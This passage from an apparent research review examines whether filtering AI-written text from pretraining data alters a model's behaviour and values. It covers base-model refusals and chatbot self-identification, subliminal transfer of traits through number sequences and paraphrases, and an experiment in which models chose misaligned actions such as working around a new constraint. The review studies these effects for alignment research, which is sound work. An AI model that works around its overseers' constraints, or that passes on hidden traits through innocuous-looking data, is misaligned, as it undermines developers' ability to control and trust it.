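Drayson and colleagues found that weighting generally preserved the diversity of the models' output, which is mildly reassuring. But they measured repeated phrases and overall similarity to human text, not whether particular facts survived, and their source data had few minority styles to lose. Researchers could check for thinner tails without training a model by running a filter on a control crawl and counting how many rare names, words and subjects disappear, compared with removing the same number of pages at random.

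## Effects on a model's behaviour and values

No published study appears to have trained matched models on web text with and without an AI-text filter and then compared their behaviour or values. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* leaves open whether the AI text in Common Crawl will do any harm. An early thesis, *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT-generated text on downstream tasks* (2023), examined the effects of artificial text in pretraining, but on task performance rather than values. In the closest experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed text about AI, regardless of who had written it. The evidence on AI-text filters is therefore indirect, and comes from the ways AI text could affect a model and the effects of other changes to pretraining data.

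### Assistant habits in base models

A base model has finished pretraining but not the later stages that turn it into an assistant. If it already refuses requests or calls itself ChatGPT, web text is a likely source of that behaviour.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests and checked whether each reply began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the assistants built from them. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

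Chatbot text can't be the only cause, because LLaMA 1, whose web text dates from before November 2022, refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, but the two newer models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, often refused the way a chatbot does. In those two, the team also found a direction in the internal activations that controls refusal in both the base model and the assistant. Removing it from the base model's activations almost eliminated refusals, but this didn't work on LLaMA 1.

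One explanation is that the newer models learned to refuse like a chatbot from transcripts on the web, and that later training only strengthened this. But Gemma's developers also filtered unsafe text out of its corpus, and Qwen's may have added synthetic instructions. LLaMA 1 is a weaker model too, which could explain some of the difference.

Much of the assistant's character may come from human writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified an internal direction associated with the assistant persona in two tuned models and added it to the matching base models. When the base models then completed descriptions of themselves, they tended to present themselves as helpful kinds of people. An AI-text filter would leave most of the writing about such people in the corpus.

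Claims to be a particular chatbot are easier to connect with recent text. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers put 22 identity questions to the base model OLMo-3-32B, eight times each. It identified itself as GPT in 25.6% of the answers and as Claude in 4.0%. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 1,000 everyday questions and answers, after removing any that named a model or an AI company. Fine-tuning on answers by people raised the GPT rate to 45.5%, and fine-tuning on answers by GPT-4o raised it to 70.5%. Answers by Claude Sonnet 4 raised the Claude rate to 52.8%, compared with 2.8% after the human answers.

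The base model had evidently learned to associate a style with a name. Across nine base models, the effect was larger in those with more recent training data, and it was absent for GPT in Pythia, whose corpus predates ChatGPT. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in "caveman" English, the effect nearly disappeared in two of the three assistants they tested.

Removing most chatbot prose might weaken these associations, but it would leave human articles about chatbots, and OLMo-3's corpus mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. The jump to 45.5% after purely human answers also suggests that the question-and-answer format is enough to make the model produce the name. All these figures come from single training runs.

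A model can adopt a chatbot's name without adopting its opinions. A large Qwen assistant identified itself as Claude 40.3% of the time after tuning on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after tuning on human answers. Yet it did not adopt Claude's positions on 20 sensitive questions about China. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while Claude and GPT-4o hedged in all of theirs.

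Models sometimes still identify themselves by the wrong name after later training. In a test of 190 models, *Who do LLMs self identify as* found that about 8% of answers to short identity questions gave a name other than the model's own, though the rate for the median model was below 1%. Some developers may also have trained directly on the output of another company's chatbot, which would have the same effect without any web text.

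Stock phrases are the easiest habit to remove. In a benchmark for AI-text detectors, *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) counted 13,261 stock openings in texts by Claude Instant and 1,703 refusals in texts by Google's PaLM. People can delete such phrases before publishing, so the counts don't show how common the phrases are on the web. A developer could find the remaining ones with a text search, which needs no classifier and wouldn't remove human-written pages for having a similar style.

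### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every continuation that contains anything else, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. The student then answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

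In the original experiments, this worked when the teacher and student shared a base model and mostly failed otherwise. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the starting point by a small change Δ, and the matrix *J* describes how the outputs on the training text respond to each parameter. If the student begins at the same point and takes one small step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, then

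student's step = η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ

overlap with the teacher's change = Δ<sup>T</sup>(η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is guaranteed not to be negative only if the student and teacher start from the same point. In that case, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the training text is only numbers.

Newer experiments show that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teacher models. They counted the runs in which the student's probability of naming its teacher's favourite animal was higher than in every control run. Chance alone would rarely produce this result in more than about 6% of runs.

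| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models, different starting parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

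*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested larger models by training OLMo and Qwen students on each other's numbers, and found no transfer for cats, dogs or tigers.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect occurs when training updates the whole network, as pretraining does. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned every parameter. The effect also depended on context. A student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time under the system prompt (the standing instruction) it had trained with, but only 12.9% with an empty one. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they updated every parameter, but their model had only 160 million parameters.

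Models can also pass on traits through prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase unrelated text, and kept only the faithful paraphrases. Training a student model on these raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The student picked up the preference even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Paraphrases are closer to what is on the web than number sequences are, since people often ask chatbots to reword their drafts.

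The effect is likely to be weaker in a mixed crawl. A new pretraining run normally starts from fresh random parameters, so it doesn't share a starting point with the models that wrote the pages. The crawl also combines text from many models, written under many different instructions, with a large amount of human writing. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the student's preference weakened as the researchers replaced more of the teacher's numbers with unrelated ones. Timing may also matter, since transfer through numbers in small Pythia models stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply.

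The experiments don't establish that a student acquires values either. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that they use teachers that favour the trait, so the results can't distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to mention them. The effect may also fade over generations. In an experiment described in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), seven traits generally weakened or held steady over repeated rounds of training, and grew only in rare runs that also made the model's writing worse.

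If subliminal learning does occur in pretraining, an AI-text filter might remove data that a filter for particular subjects can't catch, such as a list of numbers that passes on a model's preference for cats. The AI-text filter would have to detect that model's output, however, and detectors often miss text from the newest models.

### Text about AI

A model may also learn how to behave as an AI from descriptions of AI systems in its training data. Tice and colleagues tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens, mostly web text, and then on about 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents.

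The researchers trained four models, the first on unfiltered data. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with fiction about hostile robots and similar characters. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating documents that had passed. For the other two, they kept the unfiltered data and added about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

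The test put each model in the role of an AI assistant choosing between two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the people in charge would want. For example, the assistant might have to choose between accepting a new constraint and working around it. The synthetic documents covered scenarios from the first set of questions below but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
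|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The differences shrank but did not disappear after all four models went through the same later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better than the unfiltered one, so bad examples don't always leave a model worse off. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and a forced choice between two options is weak evidence of how a model would act with real tools and goals.

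An AI-text filter would not reproduce the second row of the table, because it selects pages by how they read. It would keep a human-written novel about a murderous computer and remove a chatbot's article about safe AI. DCLM's web pages predate 2023, so nearly all the discussion of AI in the pretraining corpus must have been written by humans. A perfect AI-text filter would therefore have left the source of most of that 45% in place. It would also have removed all the synthetic documents that produced the best result, unless the developers exempted them.

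The effect of filtering a recent crawl would depend on how negatively people and chatbots each write about AI. Suppose a third of all pages about AI are AI-written, and 30% of those are negative, compared with 60% of the human-written ones. Half of all pages about AI are then negative. A filter with a sensitivity of 72% and a false positive rate of 4.5% would raise that share to 56%, even though it does not target pages about AI. If chatbots wrote more negatively than people, filtering would lower the share. Nobody appears to have measured the percentage of negative pages for either group.

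### Whose views a model reproduces

An AI-text filter's mistakes could also affect a model's behaviour and values, because detectors flag some human styles more than others, and models carry traces of how developers filtered their training data. The claim that wrongly removing human-written pages changes a model's opinions is still an inference.

In the earlier example, group B writes 10% of the human pages and loses 5% of them to the filter, while group A loses 1%. If 40% of A's pages and 80% of B's support some policy, overall support is roughly 44% both before and after filtering. It falls to about 42% if A and B instead lose pages at the average rates at which seven older detectors misclassified American and TOEFL essays, respectively. The shift would be larger on a subject that group B mainly writes about, such as life in its own region.

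The best measurements of whose text gets removed come from studying filters other than AI-text classifiers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two classifiers, all intended to remove hateful, toxic or sexual text, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%) than of those that mentioned cisgender people (5.7%). Two annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged.

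Those filters react to words about a group, while an AI-text filter reacts to writing style. It could remove a community's own account of itself and keep an outsider's article about that community. The study also didn't train a model, so it shows that text was lost, but not that a model's views changed.

If AI-written pages say much the same things, removing them could widen the range of opinion in the training data by giving more weight to human pages, which vary more. Whether this gain exceeds the loss of human pages removed by mistake probably differs by subject and language.

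### Removing hazardous text

Developers have shown that removing documents with a classifier can change what a model knows. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The team first compared classifiers on harmful and harmless documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Prompting the same model to judge them gave an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. The large model cost too much to run on a whole corpus, so the team used the small one for the first pass. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples.

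At the chosen threshold, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Scores on general knowledge, science, prose, code and mathematics did not drop significantly.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the large model as a second check on documents that the small classifier had flagged. Although the large model had done best on the synthetic documents, this combination slightly raised the hazardous score instead of lowering it. They suspect the cause was a distribution shift between synthetic and real documents. A developer who picks an AI-text detector by its benchmark scores runs the same risk, because the benchmark texts may differ from the pretraining data.

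Weapons knowledge is also easier to filter out than values. It is concentrated in a limited set of documents, and a model that never sees a procedure has difficulty reciting it. A habit such as hedging appears in many human and AI pages on every subject, so the pages a filter misses could be enough to teach it.

### Adding AI-written reflections

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added AI text to pretraining to give a model better values. They wrote a constitution, a document that sets out how the assistant should behave, and had a Qwen model use it to write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Each reflection, averaging 53 tokens, was inserted at a random point in its document, preceded by a marker for the assistant. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The reflections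 added only 0.55% to the corpus.

The team trained 3-billion-parameter models with reflections throughout pretraining, only near the end, or not at all. In another version, the model learned nothing from the harmful documents. All the models then received the same further training on answers written in the reflections' persona.

Adding reflections throughout pretraining had the largest effect on values. The resulting model followed the constitution more closely and chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than the model without reflections. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the models without early reflections favoured learning and creativity. Neither adding reflections only near the end of pretraining nor removing the harmful documents improved choices in the dilemmas. Late reflections were still enough to make the model harder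 to trick into answering harmful requests.

Smaller models trained on AI-written summaries or third-person reflections followed the constitution about as well as those trained without any reflections, so AI authorship did not explain the difference. The gain on dilemmas appeared only when later training used answers in the matching persona.

This result is a clear counterexample to the view that AI text is bad for a model's values. However, the team chose the values, the generator and the documents, and checked the quality of the reflections, while a travel site generating hotel descriptions in bulk does none of this. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI text on the web is good for a model's values.

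### Protection against loss of useful examples

The case for filtering is strongest when the text would teach a model habits from another company's product. A developer has no use for a base model that calls itself GPT or copies another company's style of refusal. Text from an unknown model may also carry traits that nobody chose.

To improve a model's values, the evidence favours adding good examples over removing text by its origin. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding documents that made up about 1% of the corpus reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, while removing over 9% of the corpus reduced them by 14. They suggest that the filtered model did less well because its training data contained very few examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation. A web page on which a chatbot declines to help with a scam and explains why could be a similarly useful example, but an AI-text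 filter would tend to remove it.

With the added documents, average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points, though with one run per version some of that could be chance. When Tice and colleagues combined the two methods, removing text about AI and adding the good examples, the result was about the same as adding the examples alone. That gives little reason to expect filtering to improve values much further, though a filter based on authorship might behave differently.

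### The comparison that would decide

A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different selections of pages from a recent crawl. One selection would leave out the pages the classifier flags. Another should leave out the same number of tokens at random, as in a test for model collapse. Preferably, another would leave out unflagged pages matched to the flagged ones by site, subject, language and length.

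| Comparison | Difference that it measures |
|---|---|
| All pages and random removal | Having less text |
| Random removal and AI-text filter | Everything that the detector selects |
| Matched removal and AI-text filter | The way the pages are written, as far as possible |
| Random removal and AI-text filter, on a control crawl | Losing human pages by mistake |

Minder and colleagues used a technique that would make the comparison cleaner. To train their filtered model, they kept the harmful documents in the training batches but ignored the model's errors on them, so it learned nothing from predicting their words. With this technique, every model could train on the same batches in the same order, and only the choice of ignored documents would differ.

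Researchers would first test the base models with identity questions, harmful and harmless requests, and the choices that Tice and colleagues used. To find out whose writing each model had learned, they could measure how well it predicts new human text from different communities and compare its opinions with surveys of those communities. They would then give all the models the same later training and repeat the tests, since an effect that disappears after that training matters much less to users.

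Each version also needs several runs. If results from identical runs have a standard deviation of *s* percentage points, detecting a difference of *d* points takes roughly 16*s*²/*d*² runs per version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection. With *s* = 3 and *d* = 5, that is about six runs. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 chip-hours per run, so the first three versions alone would take 18 runs and about 360,000 chip-hours.

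Smaller models would cost far less to train, but finding no change in their values would not rule one out at full scale. In Minder and colleagues' work, scores on moral dilemmas improved by only about two points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, compared with 18 for the larger model.

If the filtered models named other companies' chatbots less often than the random-removal models but made the same moral choices, filtering would be useful mainly for removing habits copied from other chatbots. If the filtered models made worse moral choices, the filter would probably have removed useful examples. The runs on the control crawl would show whether the loss of human-written pages could explain the worse choices instead.
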